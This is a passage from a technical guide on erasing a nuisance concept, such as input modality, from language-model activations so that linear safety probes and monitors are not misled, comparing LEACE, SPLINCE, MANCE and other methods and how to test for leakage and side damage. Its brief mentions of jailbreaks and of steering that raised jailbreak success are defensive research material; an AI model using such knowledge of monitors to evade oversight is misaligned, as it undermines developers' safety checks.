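LEACE also needs more data than centering does. The weights g depend on the whole covariance matrix, which has more than a million distinct entries for 1,536-dimensional activations. With 512 prompts, the size of Varshney's sample, some g will separate the two groups perfectly by chance. The edit then appears to change those prompts' activations almost as little as centering does, but g estimates the modality of new prompts poorly. A developer can fit the covariance on a much larger unlabelled sample, or shrink it towards a simpler matrix, which makes the edit more stable but no longer exactly optimal.

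### Earlier methods

Iterative nullspace projection removes the direction of a trained probe's weights instead of δ. The two directions usually differ, so part of δ remains. The class averages therefore still differ, and the next probe detects the concept again. Adversarial erasure trains a projection and a classifier against each other until the classifier fails. On embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model, it came close to perfect erasure with a small edit, but LEACE was around a hundred times faster.

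Mean projection (2022) projects out δ. Spectral attribute removal, or SAL (2023), finds the main directions of Σ_XZ and projects those out. For two groups, the methods are the same operation. Both remove enough to guarantee linear guardedness, although the original papers did not prove this. However, their orthogonal projections change the activations more than necessary.

*LEACE* reports a test on short biographies in which a linear classifier predicted each person's profession from BERT's last layer. Removing gender from that layer lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Linear guardedness equalises average scores between men and women overall, but not necessarily within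 each profession, so a refitted classifier can still recognise a profession more often for one gender.

### Erasing parts of speech

The choice of method can change what an experiment seems to show about a model. *LEACE* repeats a study that removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from one BERT layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. To remove the 18 part-of-speech categories, the LEACE method deleted 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection deleted 360, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. The damage peaked at layer 6 with nullspace projection but at layer 11 with LEACE, which changed the model's predictions only mildly before layer 8. A researcher who had used only nullspace projection would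 have wrongly concluded that BERT relies most on part-of-speech information at layer 6.

Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer. It fits the edit for the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through to the next layer, and repeats. It fits the edits in sequence because each one changes the activations that the next layer produces. If they were all fitted on the unmodified model and then switched on together, the later ones might fail to erase the concept.

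The scrubbing experiment covered seven language models from two families, LLaMA and Pythia. For each family, the researchers used about four million tokens to fit the edits and another four million to test the result. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech tags. As a control, the researchers deleted random subspaces of the same size. The table gives prediction error in bits per byte. The last column is the error of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

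| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
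| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletion had almost no effect, so the damage came from the particular directions the edits removed. SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model. *LEACE* interprets the difference as collateral damage and concludes that using SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the models rely on parts of speech.

The same reasoning applies to some of LEACE's own results. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone requires no knowledge of parts of speech, but three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE. At least part of their error must therefore come from frozen layers processing the edited activations incorrectly. The LLaMA results are easier to explain by a loss of grammatical information, although part of speech depends so closely on the word itself that erasing one inevitably removes some information about the other.

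### SPLINCE

If the developer has labels for the protected concept, the edit can take it into account. Holstege and colleagues do this with SPLINCE, which early versions of their paper call SPLICE. It keeps LEACE's condition for the nuisance Z and adds a second one for the protected label Y:

Cov(PX, Z) = 0
Cov(PX, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

For two yes-or-no concepts, this means that P sends the difference of means for modality, δ_m, to zero and leaves the difference of means for harm, δ_h, unchanged. Of the edits that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE changes the activations least. It still moves activations along δ_m, but the weights g now have the least variance subject to g·δ_m = 1 and g·δ_h = 0. The edit therefore measures modality in a way that doesn't respond to harm.

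For centered activations, the general solution is

P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

where W whitens the data as before. The columns of U span everything perpendicular to WΣ_XZ, so the map deletes the nuisance directions. The columns of V span the outputs. They include the protected directions WΣ_XY and everything perpendicular to both sets of directions. The inverse of UᵀV exists as long as no combination of the protected directions is also a nuisance direction.

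Keeping the protected covariance requires a larger edit. For two yes-or-no concepts, the mean squared change is LEACE's multiplied by 1/(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between δ_m and δ_h after whitening, so more overlap again means a larger change. In the running example, c is −0.5 and the change rises from 0.375 to 0.5. The harm direction stays at (1, 0), so the fixed probe responds to harm at full strength. The four requests score −1, 0, 0 and 1, with the middle two still tied.

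No projection that deletes (0, 1) can break that tie, which follows from the theorem about projections with a common kernel. Let P and Q be two of them. The difference between Qx and x lies in the kernel of Q, and so in the kernel of P. Therefore

PQx = Px

and likewise QPx = Qx. A linear map turns either output into the other, so every linear readout available after one projection is available after the other. Without regularisation, retraining finds the same best predictions in both cases.

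The kernel thus determines which linear information is lost. Changing the range can't restore any of it, but the range determines how the remaining information is presented to a readout that isn't retrained. The range also matters when retraining with a penalty on large weights. If a projection shrinks the harm signal to a tenth, a new probe needs weights ten times as large to use it, and those weights incur a larger penalty. SPLINCE can help in both cases, but it has no advantage over LEACE or mean projection for an unregularised probe trained after the edit.

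#### Results and limits

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on biographies, with gender as the nuisance and profession as the protected label, and on WinoBias, a benchmark that measures whether a model relies on occupational stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. SPLINCE generally kept more main-task information than the earlier methods. Their theorem implies that this advantage comes from frozen or regularised readouts.

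Protecting a concept is harder when it and the nuisance factor are both about gender. A word like "actress" refers to a woman by definition, while "nurse" suggests one only by stereotype. A good edit would stop stereotypes from influencing the model's choice of pronoun without changing the influence of factual gender.

If the two concepts are correlated, SPLINCE can make the model respond more strongly to factual gender than it did before, which is also a distortion. Suppose factual gender and stereotype each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and that a pronoun score responds to them with coefficients of 1 and 0.5. The covariance between the score and factual gender is then 1.15, of which 0.15 comes through the stereotype. SPLINCE preserves this covariance while forcing the covariance with the stereotype to zero. The only coefficients that satisfy both conditions are about 1.26 for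 factual gender and −0.38 for the stereotype, so the score now responds too strongly to factual gender and negatively to the stereotype.

Modality and harm can interact in the same way. In the earlier dataset, where 50% of texts and 20% of images were harmful, the difference of means was b − 0.3a, with b the modality direction and a the harm direction. Any projection that deletes this vector sends b and 0.3a to the same point. A harmless image therefore ends up 30% of the way from a harmless text to a harmful one, and SPLINCE's second condition doesn't prevent this. A developer who has harm labels should use them to balance the data before fitting the projection.

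SPLINCE's two conditions concern averages and covariances, and they hold only at the layer where the developer applies it. If that is a middle layer, many non-linear layers follow, and these can respond to features of the activations that neither condition controls. Near the output, there is less remaining computation for those features to affect, and the final readout is close to linear.

### Protecting a concept by deleting less

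Some methods protect a concept by changing the kernel. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) starts with a set of directions to erase and a set to retain. It subtracts from the erase directions any component in the span of the retained ones, then projects out what remains. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), which deals with image generators, describes the same operation and a softer one that downweights the retained directions according to how much the retained examples vary along them. The first operation leaves every retained direction unchanged.

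However, the part of the nuisance that overlaps with the concept also stays. Suppose harm is u = (1, 0) and modality is v = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the part of v along u leaves (0, 0.8), and projecting that out sends v to (0.6, 0). The presence of an image is now indistinguishable from 0.6 units of harm. A fixed probe with weights u gives the image a score of 0.6 both before and after the edit. This may be acceptable for an image generator that should stop drawing one character without affecting similar ones, but it doesn't help a safety probe that is misled by images.

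One can also protect readouts directly. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives the smallest change to an activation x that sets one concept score to zero and keeps the other scores fixed:

x′ = x − (cᵢ·x) · C(CᵀC)⁺eᵢ

The columns of C are the weight vectors that produce the scores, cᵢ is the one whose score is to be removed, and eᵢ picks out its position. If the weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the operation is an orthogonal projection. If they overlap, the correction runs along a direction that doesn't change the other scores. The operation requires only the weights, but the guarantee holds in every case only if the weight vectors are linearly independent.

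Setting one concept's score to zero while leaving the other scores unchanged is useful for testing whether a decision depends on that concept. It doesn't correct errors the concept has already caused in other scores. If an image has lowered the harm score by one unit, an edit that preserves the harm score leaves it one unit too low. Another probe with different weights can also still detect modality after one modality score is set to zero.

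### A decision table

The right operation depends on whether the nuisance label is available at run time, what will use the edited activations, and whether the training data have labels for the protected concept. The easiest case is correcting the effect of images on an existing safety probe, because the developer knows the modality and the readout is frozen. The table assumes that one shift fits all inputs reasonably well and that the readout is close to linear. For deeper networks, its recommendations are starting points to test.

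| Nuisance label at run time | Readout | Protected labels in training data | Operation | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Frozen | Yes | Subtract the shift measured within each protected class, from the nuisance group only | The shift differs between classes or inputs |
| Known | Frozen | No | Subtract the average difference between paired inputs, from the nuisance group only | The pairs differ in more than the nuisance |
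| Known | Retrained, linear | Either | Center each group, using balanced data if possible | A non-linear classifier finds artefacts of the edit |
| Known | Retrained, non-linear | Either | LEACE, ignoring the run-time label | Non-linear traces of the nuisance remain |
| Unknown | Frozen | Yes | Balance the data, then SPLINCE | The edit amplifies noise if the concepts overlap |
| Unknown | Frozen | No | LEACE | The protected concept shrinks or changes direction |
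| Unknown | Retrained, linear, no penalty on weights | Yes | Balance the data, then LEACE; SPLINCE gives the same predictions | Linear information in the kernel is lost |
| Unknown | Retrained, linear, with a penalty | Yes | Balance the data, then SPLINCE | The gain depends on the strength of the penalty |
| Unknown | Retrained, linear | No | LEACE | The estimated direction contains some of the protected concept |

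## Checking that the nuisance is gone

After LEACE, a linear probe trained on the data used to fit the eraser will not recover the nuisance, even if the eraser works badly on new inputs. A developer therefore needs to measure leakage, the information about the nuisance that some predictor can still recover, on data that was not used to fit the eraser.

### The procedure

1. Split the data into three parts, keeping both versions of a paired request in the same part. Otherwise, a probe that has memorised a request as "text" will also answer "text" for its image version, and this error can hide leakage.
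2. Fit the eraser on the first part, then freeze it and apply it to the other two.
3. Train new probes to predict the nuisance from the edited activations in the second part. Hold back some of this part for choosing the probes' settings.
4. Measure the probes' accuracy on the third part, and compare it with always guessing the larger group.
5. Start with linear probes. If they find nothing, train nonlinear probes of several kinds and sizes, and go by the best of them.
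6. Run the model with the edit switched on, and repeat the test on activations from later layers.

The same probes should also be trained on the unedited activations, because a probe that could not detect the nuisance before the edit is no use as a test afterwards. Small differences from chance mean little, since with 2,400 test examples the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about one percentage point.

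If good nonlinear probes can't detect the nuisance at the edited layer but a probe at a later layer can, the information probably came from token positions that the developer left unedited.

Reusing a probe trained before the edit saves work, but a drop in its accuracy is weak evidence that the nuisance is gone. If an edit multiplied every activation by −1, an old probe with its threshold at zero would drop from 95% accuracy to 5%, but a new probe trained on the edited activations would again reach 95%. Adding a large multiple of the old probe's weight vector to every activation would make that probe give the same answer for every input, also without removing any information.

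### Same average, different spread

Suppose that an activation is a single number and that an image doubles the harm signal:

| Request | Activation | Activation squared |
|---|---|---|
| Text, harmless | −1 | 1 |
| Text, harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Image, harmless | −2 | 4 |
| Image, harmful | 2 | 4 |

If the four kinds of request are equally common, the activations for texts and images both average 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But a nonlinear probe that squares the activation can identify the modality every time.

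Even a linear classifier can beat chance here. If it labels everything above 1.5 as an image, it gets half the images and all the texts right, so its accuracy is 75%. This doesn't contradict linear guardedness, which is about a probe's expected loss, not its accuracy.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a more extreme case, in which a classifier that always assigns slightly more than 50% to the correct answer has almost the same loss as a coin toss but perfect accuracy. The paper therefore also defines guardedness in terms of accuracy. Suppose the two groups are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the group more than two percentage points better than chance. The paper's result then implies that any linear yes-or-no classifier flags the two groups at rates that differ by at most four points.

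A network can easily turn a difference in spread into a difference in averages. One neuron can pass on positive values, and another negative values with the sign reversed. Their sum is the activation's absolute value, which is 1 for texts and 2 for images, so a linear probe one layer later can identify the modality perfectly.

### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

This kind of leakage is common in real data. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from GloVe word vectors, an early type of word embedding. They tested the result with kernelised probes, which are linear classifiers applied to many nonlinear functions of a vector, such as products of its coordinates. After linear erasure, a linear probe's accuracy fell to 54%, but a small neural network still reached 97%. The paper's introduction gives the kernelised probe's accuracy as over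 99%, though the highest average in the detailed results is 98%.

They then tried erasing gender from the nonlinear functions themselves. When they used a polynomial kernel, the accuracy of a probe with the same kernel and settings fell to 59%. But a polynomial probe with different settings still reached 98%, and the neural network reached 97% whichever kernel they used for erasure. An eraser that makes one nonlinear probe fail may therefore have removed only the information that probe used.

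### Leakage through a classifier's answers

A linear layer can bring back a concept that a linear eraser has removed, although some earlier work assumed it could not. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves that classifiers with two possible answers cannot recover the concept, under a simplifying assumption about the probabilities they give. It also shows that classifiers with more answers can. Linear erasure therefore doesn't guarantee that the final layer of a language model cannot recover the concept.

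Suppose image activations are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), text activations are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and all four positions are equally common. Both groups average (0, 0). A classifier with one answer for each position computes a linear score for every answer and picks the highest. Each score has the same average for texts and images, but you can tell the position, and therefore the modality, from the chosen answer. Picking the highest score is nonlinear, and a language model does the same when it picks its most likely next word.

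The researchers tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies, after removing gender with an adversarial linear method. When they trained classifiers to leak as much about gender as possible, four to eight possible answers were enough to recover almost all the information about it. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked very little. The experiment shows that a classifier with many possible answers can leak gender, but the researchers did not measure how much an ordinary one does.

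### Erasers that target nonlinear traces

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use density matching, which tries to make the groups' whole distributions equal and not just their averages. They choose how many dimensions to keep, then adjust an orthogonal projection step by step to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. For two groups, this is

average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

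If the similarity between two activations falls along a bell curve as the distance between them grows, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example where images double the harm signal, the averages are equal, but a curve of width 1 gives 0.57 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.45. The best version of the method applies LEACE first, because the matching step doesn't explicitly force the averages to be equal.

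On biographies, a projection that kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions lowered the accuracy of nonlinear probes for gender from 99.4% to 55.9%. Always guessing the larger gender group would give 53.5%. The same projection lowered accuracy on profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered accuracy to 54.1% on both gender and profession.

A projection can only delete directions. In the one-number example, it can hide the modality only by deleting the number, which also deletes the harm signal. A nonlinear edit could keep the sign and discard the size, which would remove the modality without losing any information about harm.

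Obliviator, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, makes nonlinear edits of this kind. It uses a measure of dependence called HSIC, which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activation and smooth functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. Each round has two steps:

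1. Train a small network whose output has low HSIC with the nuisance and high HSIC with the original activation, the network's own input and, if labels are available, the protected concept.
2. Find the functions of that output that vary most closely with the things to keep, among those with zero covariance with the nuisance. These functions are the input to the next round.

Akbari and colleagues measured leakage as the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes. On three datasets with a fine-tuned BERT, the best earlier method left 12 to 14 points of leakage, while Obliviator brought leakage close to chance. Removing dialect reduced sentiment accuracy more in a skewed sample, where 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, than in balanced data.

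Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, and its coordinates have new meanings. A new classifier can work with this output, but the remaining layers of the original model can't use it as it is.

### MANCE

The most recent of these methods, from July 2026, keeps the original coordinates. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the observation that natural activations, those produced by ordinary inputs, fill only a small part of the space. They propose that an edit will spare other concepts better if it keeps activations close to this region. MANCE works as follows:

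1. Train a nonlinear probe to predict the nuisance.
2. For each activation, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited activations, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
3. Find the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest. Keep only the part that lies within the neighbours' directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
4. Shrink or reverse the activation's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.
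5. Repeat for 60 rounds, training a new probe every eight rounds because each edit removes the signal that is easiest to detect and may leave others.

A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most.

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods in 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender and safety. In the other 80, they removed each of 40 facial attributes from image embeddings, once with each of two sets of control concepts. The table gives the average percent accuracy of new nonlinear probes for the language models. The last column gives the change in accuracy on a control concept, which was answer preference for sycophancy, profession for gender and helpfulness for safety.

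| Removed concept | Larger group | After LEACE | After also deleting two directions of unequal spread | After MANCE++ | Control after MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 | −0.4 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 | −1.4 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 | 0.0 |

After LEACE, unequal spread in two directions accounted for nearly all the leakage about sycophancy, about half the leakage about safety, and roughly a quarter of the leakage about gender.

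To compare methods, the researchers limited how much accuracy each could lose on the control concept. With a limit of three points, average leakage on the language models was 18.6 points for LEACE, 4.0 for Obliviator and 0.0 for MANCE++. The MANCE++ average excludes the two settings, out of 39, in which the method exceeded the limit.

For faces, the result depended on how closely the control concepts were related to the removed attribute. When the controls were the five least related attributes, MANCE++ stayed within a one-point limit for 39 of the 40 attributes and Obliviator for 15. With the five most related, these numbers fell to 19 and 2. One of the harder tasks was removing "male" while keeping "wearing lipstick", two labels with a correlation of about −0.8.

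The leakage figures are probably too low. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe predicted gender no better than chance after LEACE, but reached 60.6% after two directions were also deleted. Deleting directions can't add information, so the first probe must have missed some. The leakage probes had 128 hidden units and 200 training steps, compared with 512 and 800 for the probes inside MANCE. The researchers also chose each method's best round on the same data they used to report its leakage.

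The results for gender are also open to doubt. New probes could still predict profession almost as well as before, and profession is strongly correlated with gender in the biographies, so guessing gender from profession should still be more accurate than always guessing the larger group. The same objection applies to Obliviator. Akbari and colleagues report that it brought accuracy on gender close to chance in one language model, with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession.

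The averages make the comparison between the two methods look clearer than it is. MANCE trains against the same type of probe that measures the leakage, which may favour it. The paper also gives conflicting counts of how often Obliviator stayed within the three-point limit, with 13 settings in one table and all 39 in another. Obliviator's leakage was mostly about gender. It never reduced gender leakage to chance within a five-point limit, while MANCE++ did so for 12 of the 13 models.

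#### Does staying near natural activations spare other concepts?

To test their hypothesis, Avitan and colleagues compared MANCE++ with a version that could move activations in any direction. With a three-point limit, this version left 9.8 points of leakage and stayed within the limit in only 30 of the 39 language settings. They attribute the difference to MANCE++'s restriction on direction.

But the second version also had no limit on how far it moved each activation. Both versions multiply the activation's component along the chosen direction by a step size. MANCE++ sets the step size separately for each activation, while the second version used the average, 29.31, for all of them. Suppose two activations have components of 0.1 and 10, and MANCE++ moves each by its limit of one unit. It uses step sizes of 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. Applying 5.05 to both would move the first by about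 0.5 and the second by 50.5. Moving an activation that far could damage other concepts, whichever direction it moves.

A fair comparison would move each activation the same distance in both versions. A control that restricts the edits to an equal number of random directions would also help. If random directions worked just as well, closeness to natural activations would not be the explanation.

There is also reason to expect the idea to fail for closely related concepts. In natural photographs, people who look less male are more likely to be wearing lipstick, so an edit that moves towards such faces may change both attributes. The lower success rate with related attributes is consistent with this, though other methods had the same difficulty. The experiments so far show that MANCE erases concepts well, but not that it does so because it restricts the direction of its edits.

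### Is complete nonlinear removal infeasible?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that it is impossible in general to remove harmful concepts from a language model without damaging its other abilities. Their theorem covers any edit r, linear or not, whose output r(x) is statistically independent of the label z. They measure damage by the mean squared distance between r(x) and the original activation x. Assuming that x and z are dependent, they conclude that the least damaging edit replaces every activation with the overall average μ, which destroys all the information.

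The proof expands the squared distance:

E‖r(x) − x‖² = E‖r(x) − μ‖² + E‖x − μ‖² − 2E[(r(x) − μ)·(x − μ)]

If the last term were zero, any edit with a varying output would do more damage than the constant one. The proof doesn't establish that the term is zero, because it depends on a false step from r(x) being independent of z to r(x) being constant once z is known. Independence only means that r(x) has the same distribution for every value of z, so r(x) can still vary within each group.

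The example where images double the harm signal is a counterexample. Let r(x) be 1.5 when x is positive and −1.5 when it is negative. The output doesn't depend on the modality and keeps all the information about harm. Every activation moves by 0.5, so the mean squared distance is 0.25. Replacing every activation with the average, 0, gives a mean squared distance of 2.5. The last term of the expansion is −4.5, not zero, and the sum is 2.25 + 2.5 − 4.5 = 0.25.

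The theorem is therefore false as stated. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an edit that guarantees complete erasure when activations can take only finitely many values and their distribution is known, though that distribution may be hard to estimate from a small sample.

Zhao and Gordon showed that if the nuisance and the protected concept are dependent, removing the nuisance completely also removes information about the concept. Yang and colleagues report that two existing methods of editing activations often failed against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. This is evidence against those methods, but a better edit may exist. They instead train the model to name any harmful concepts in a request before it replies, which is meant to make harmful and harmless requests easier to separate linearly.

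### When linear removal is enough

Linear removal is enough when a linear monitor reads the edited activations directly and the developer only needs its average score to be the same for both groups. If the monitor flags requests that score above a threshold, the developer should also compare how often it flags each group. In the one-number example, a monitor with a threshold of 0 flags exactly the harmful requests, but with a threshold of 1.5 it flags the harmful images and misses the harmful texts. A linear eraser would not fix this, because it would leave these activations unchanged.

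Linear removal is not enough when the rest of the network uses the activations, because the next nonlinear layer may turn a difference in spread into a difference in averages. Even concept scrubbing protects only against linear readouts at each layer. Nonlinear erasers may remove more, but density matching, Obliviator and MANCE were tested by training new classifiers on the edited activations, not by running those activations through the rest of a language model.

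The developer has to test whether the model's safety judgement still changes when the same request is sent as an image. A later probe that still detects the modality doesn't show that the edit has failed, because the model needs that information.

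## Detecting damage to other concepts and capabilities

After confirming that the nuisance is gone, a developer still has to find out what else the edit changed. Some checks take seconds and others need thousands of generated replies, so it makes sense to start with the quickest and stop at the first clear failure. Each check misses some kind of damage, so an edit that passes one still needs the next.

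| Test | What it requires | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | Activations before and after | Loss of a concept that varies little |
| Frozen probes for protected concepts | Labels, and probes trained before the edit | Damage to readouts with other weights |
| Retrained probes for protected concepts | Labels, and new training | Concepts that have shrunk or moved but remain linearly readable |
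| Next-token probabilities | Ordinary text without labels | Large changes on rare inputs |
| Capability benchmarks | Questions with known answers | Changes in safety, tone or style |
| Safety behaviour | Harmful and harmless requests, and a judge for the replies | Anything the chosen requests don't cover |

The size of an edit is the mean squared distance it moves activations, as a share of their variance. A large value is a useful warning, because an edit that deletes one direction but removes a third of the variance has probably removed something besides the nuisance. Other concepts may be damaged even when the value is small, since LEACE can erase a low-variance concept with a tiny edit.

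Frozen and retrained probes are most informative together. If the frozen probe fails and the retrained one succeeds, the concept is still in the activations, but the model's later layers may no longer use it correctly. If both fail, the edit has removed the concept, at least in linear form. A theorem by Holstege and colleagues implies that an unregularised retrained probe can't help a developer choose between LEACE and SPLINCE.

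### A classifier that never used the nuisance

Kumar and colleagues propose a stricter version of the frozen-probe test. They train the main classifier only on examples that share one value of the nuisance, so the nuisance can't help it classify them. Removing the nuisance should then not change this "clean" classifier's predictions.

Iterative nullspace projection fails the test, and a small example shows why. Suppose an activation is (t, c), where t is the task feature and c the nuisance, and the clean classifier goes by the sign of t. A perfect probe for the nuisance would have weights (0, 1). Because t and c are correlated in the training data, the probe has weights (0.6, 0.8) instead. Projecting out that direction replaces t with

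0.64t − 0.48c

The classifier's score now depends on the nuisance, which did not affect it before. An example with t = 1 and c = 2 used to score 1 and now scores −0.32, so its label flips. After the first projection, every activation lies on a single line, at position 0.8t − 0.6c. If that position still predicts the nuisance, the next probe will use it, and the next projection will reduce every activation to (0, 0). With more dimensions, this takes more rounds, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the activations get shorter with each round that removes something new.

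The classifiers that ended up guessing at random in their experiments were clean. When the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the nuisance was negation words, this happened at every correlation above zero that they tried. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping removal when the main task's accuracy begins to fall is a common precaution that can come too late. In a synthetic dataset where the main-task and nuisance labels agreed for 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall in the seventh round of removal. By then, changing the nuisance factor in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal started.

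### Next-token probabilities

For a language model, a developer can compare the next-token probabilities before the edit, p, with those after it, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(token) · log(p(token)/q(token))

The divergence between the model's next-token distributions before and after the edit is zero if nothing has changed. It requires no labels and covers the whole vocabulary, but an average over ordinary text can hide a serious failure. If the edit turns a refusal into compliance on one prompt in 1,000, with a divergence of 3 on that prompt and zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.003. The developer should therefore sort the prompts by divergence and read those with the highest values.

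The divergence also counts changes that the developer wanted. An edit that removes grammatical number ought to change the relative probabilities of "walk" and "walks". Guerner and colleagues separate this from damage by measuring only what the activation reveals about the next word once the concept's value is known, such as whether the verb will be "walk" or "go". They define two ratios:

stability = I_q(X; H_kept | C) / I(X; H | C)

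containment = 1 − I_q(X; H_deleted | C) / I(X; H | C)

Here X is the next word, C is the concept's value, H is the final activation, and H_kept and H_deleted are the parts of H that the projection keeps and deletes. The subscript q means the two parts come from different contexts. Stability is the share of other information that survives the edit. Containment is high if the deleted part carries little besides the concept. The table gives results for directions found with LEACE.

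| Concept | Model | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, English | GPT-2 large | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, English | Llama 2 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Adjective gender, French | French GPT-2 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Average over all concepts and models | | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Stability can exceed 1 because the numerator and denominator use different distributions. In Llama 2, the deleted direction carried 22% as much other information as the whole activation, yet deleting it did no measurable harm, presumably because the remaining directions carried the same information. Low containment is therefore a warning sign, while stability measures the actual loss. The averages also include opinions about restaurants, such as whether a reviewer liked the food, and stability for those concepts was as low as 0.60. A method that is safe for grammar may therefore not be safe for concepts closer to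 harmfulness. Both ratios concern a single next word at the final layer, so they don't capture errors that build up over a long reply or in the layers after an earlier edit.

### Benchmarks and safety behaviour

Capability benchmarks test whole answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results on three of them for Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model steered by adding vectors to its activations to make it more honest or compassionate. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and MT-Bench scores 80 conversations. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares each reply with one from the unsteered model, so a win rate below 50% means that steering made the replies worse. With the most robust method, the MMLU score stayed within about three points of the unsteered model's at every steering strength. With another method,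 the MT-Bench score fell when the model was steered towards honesty.

Good benchmark scores are weak evidence of safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering made jailbreaks succeed more often, while accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5%, although the detailed results include changes of 8.5 and 12.3 points. A single safety test isn't enough either. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures nine aspects of safety, including refusal, hallucination and bias, because interventions on one routinely affect others.

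To test refusal, the developer should count both how many harmful requests the edited model answers and how many harmless ones it refuses, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous.

Comparing totals can still miss most of the change. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image. Adding a safety instruction before the question lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by only 1.6 points, but 7.9% of its responses changed from a refusal to an answer and 6.3% changed the other way. Including changes in the stated reason for refusing, 21.8% of responses changed category.

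### Controls

If a benchmark score falls by two points after an edit, the particular direction removed may be the cause, or any disturbance of that size might have caused the same drop. Controls help distinguish these explanations.

A random edit of the same size as the real one shows what an arbitrary edit would do. For subtraction, the random vector only needs to be as long as the real one. Matching the size of a projection is harder because a single random direction in a 768-dimensional space contains on average 1/768 of the variance. If the nuisance direction contains 5%, deleting one random direction is a far smaller edit, and almost any real edit will look damaging by comparison. The developer would have to delete about 38 random directions to remove the same amount of variance.

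To test the procedure that produced the direction, the developer can shuffle the "image" and "text" labels, recompute the difference of means, and rescale it to the original length. Unlike a purely random vector, the result tends to point along the directions in which activations vary most, because sampling noise is largest there. If it does as much damage as the real direction, the damage is not specific to the nuisance.

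Testing the edited model on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic when the edit removes modality, shows whether the damage is general. The developer can also plot a dose-response curve by applying the edit at several strengths, for example by replacing x with x − λ(x·v)v for values of λ between 0 and 1. A linear readout's average score changes in proportion to λ, so a sudden drop in accuracy suggests that inputs have crossed a threshold or that later layers respond non-linearly. The curve also shows whether a weaker edit would remove most of the nuisance with much less damage.

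#### Erasing concepts from BERT

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment from each of BERT's 12 layers in turn. Billa measured how much closer each erasure brought pairs of inputs that differ mainly in the erased concept. A score of 0.1 means that the distance shrank by 10%. As a control, Billa used random erasures that removed the same amount of energy (squared length).

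| Erased concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sentiment | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Entailment | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

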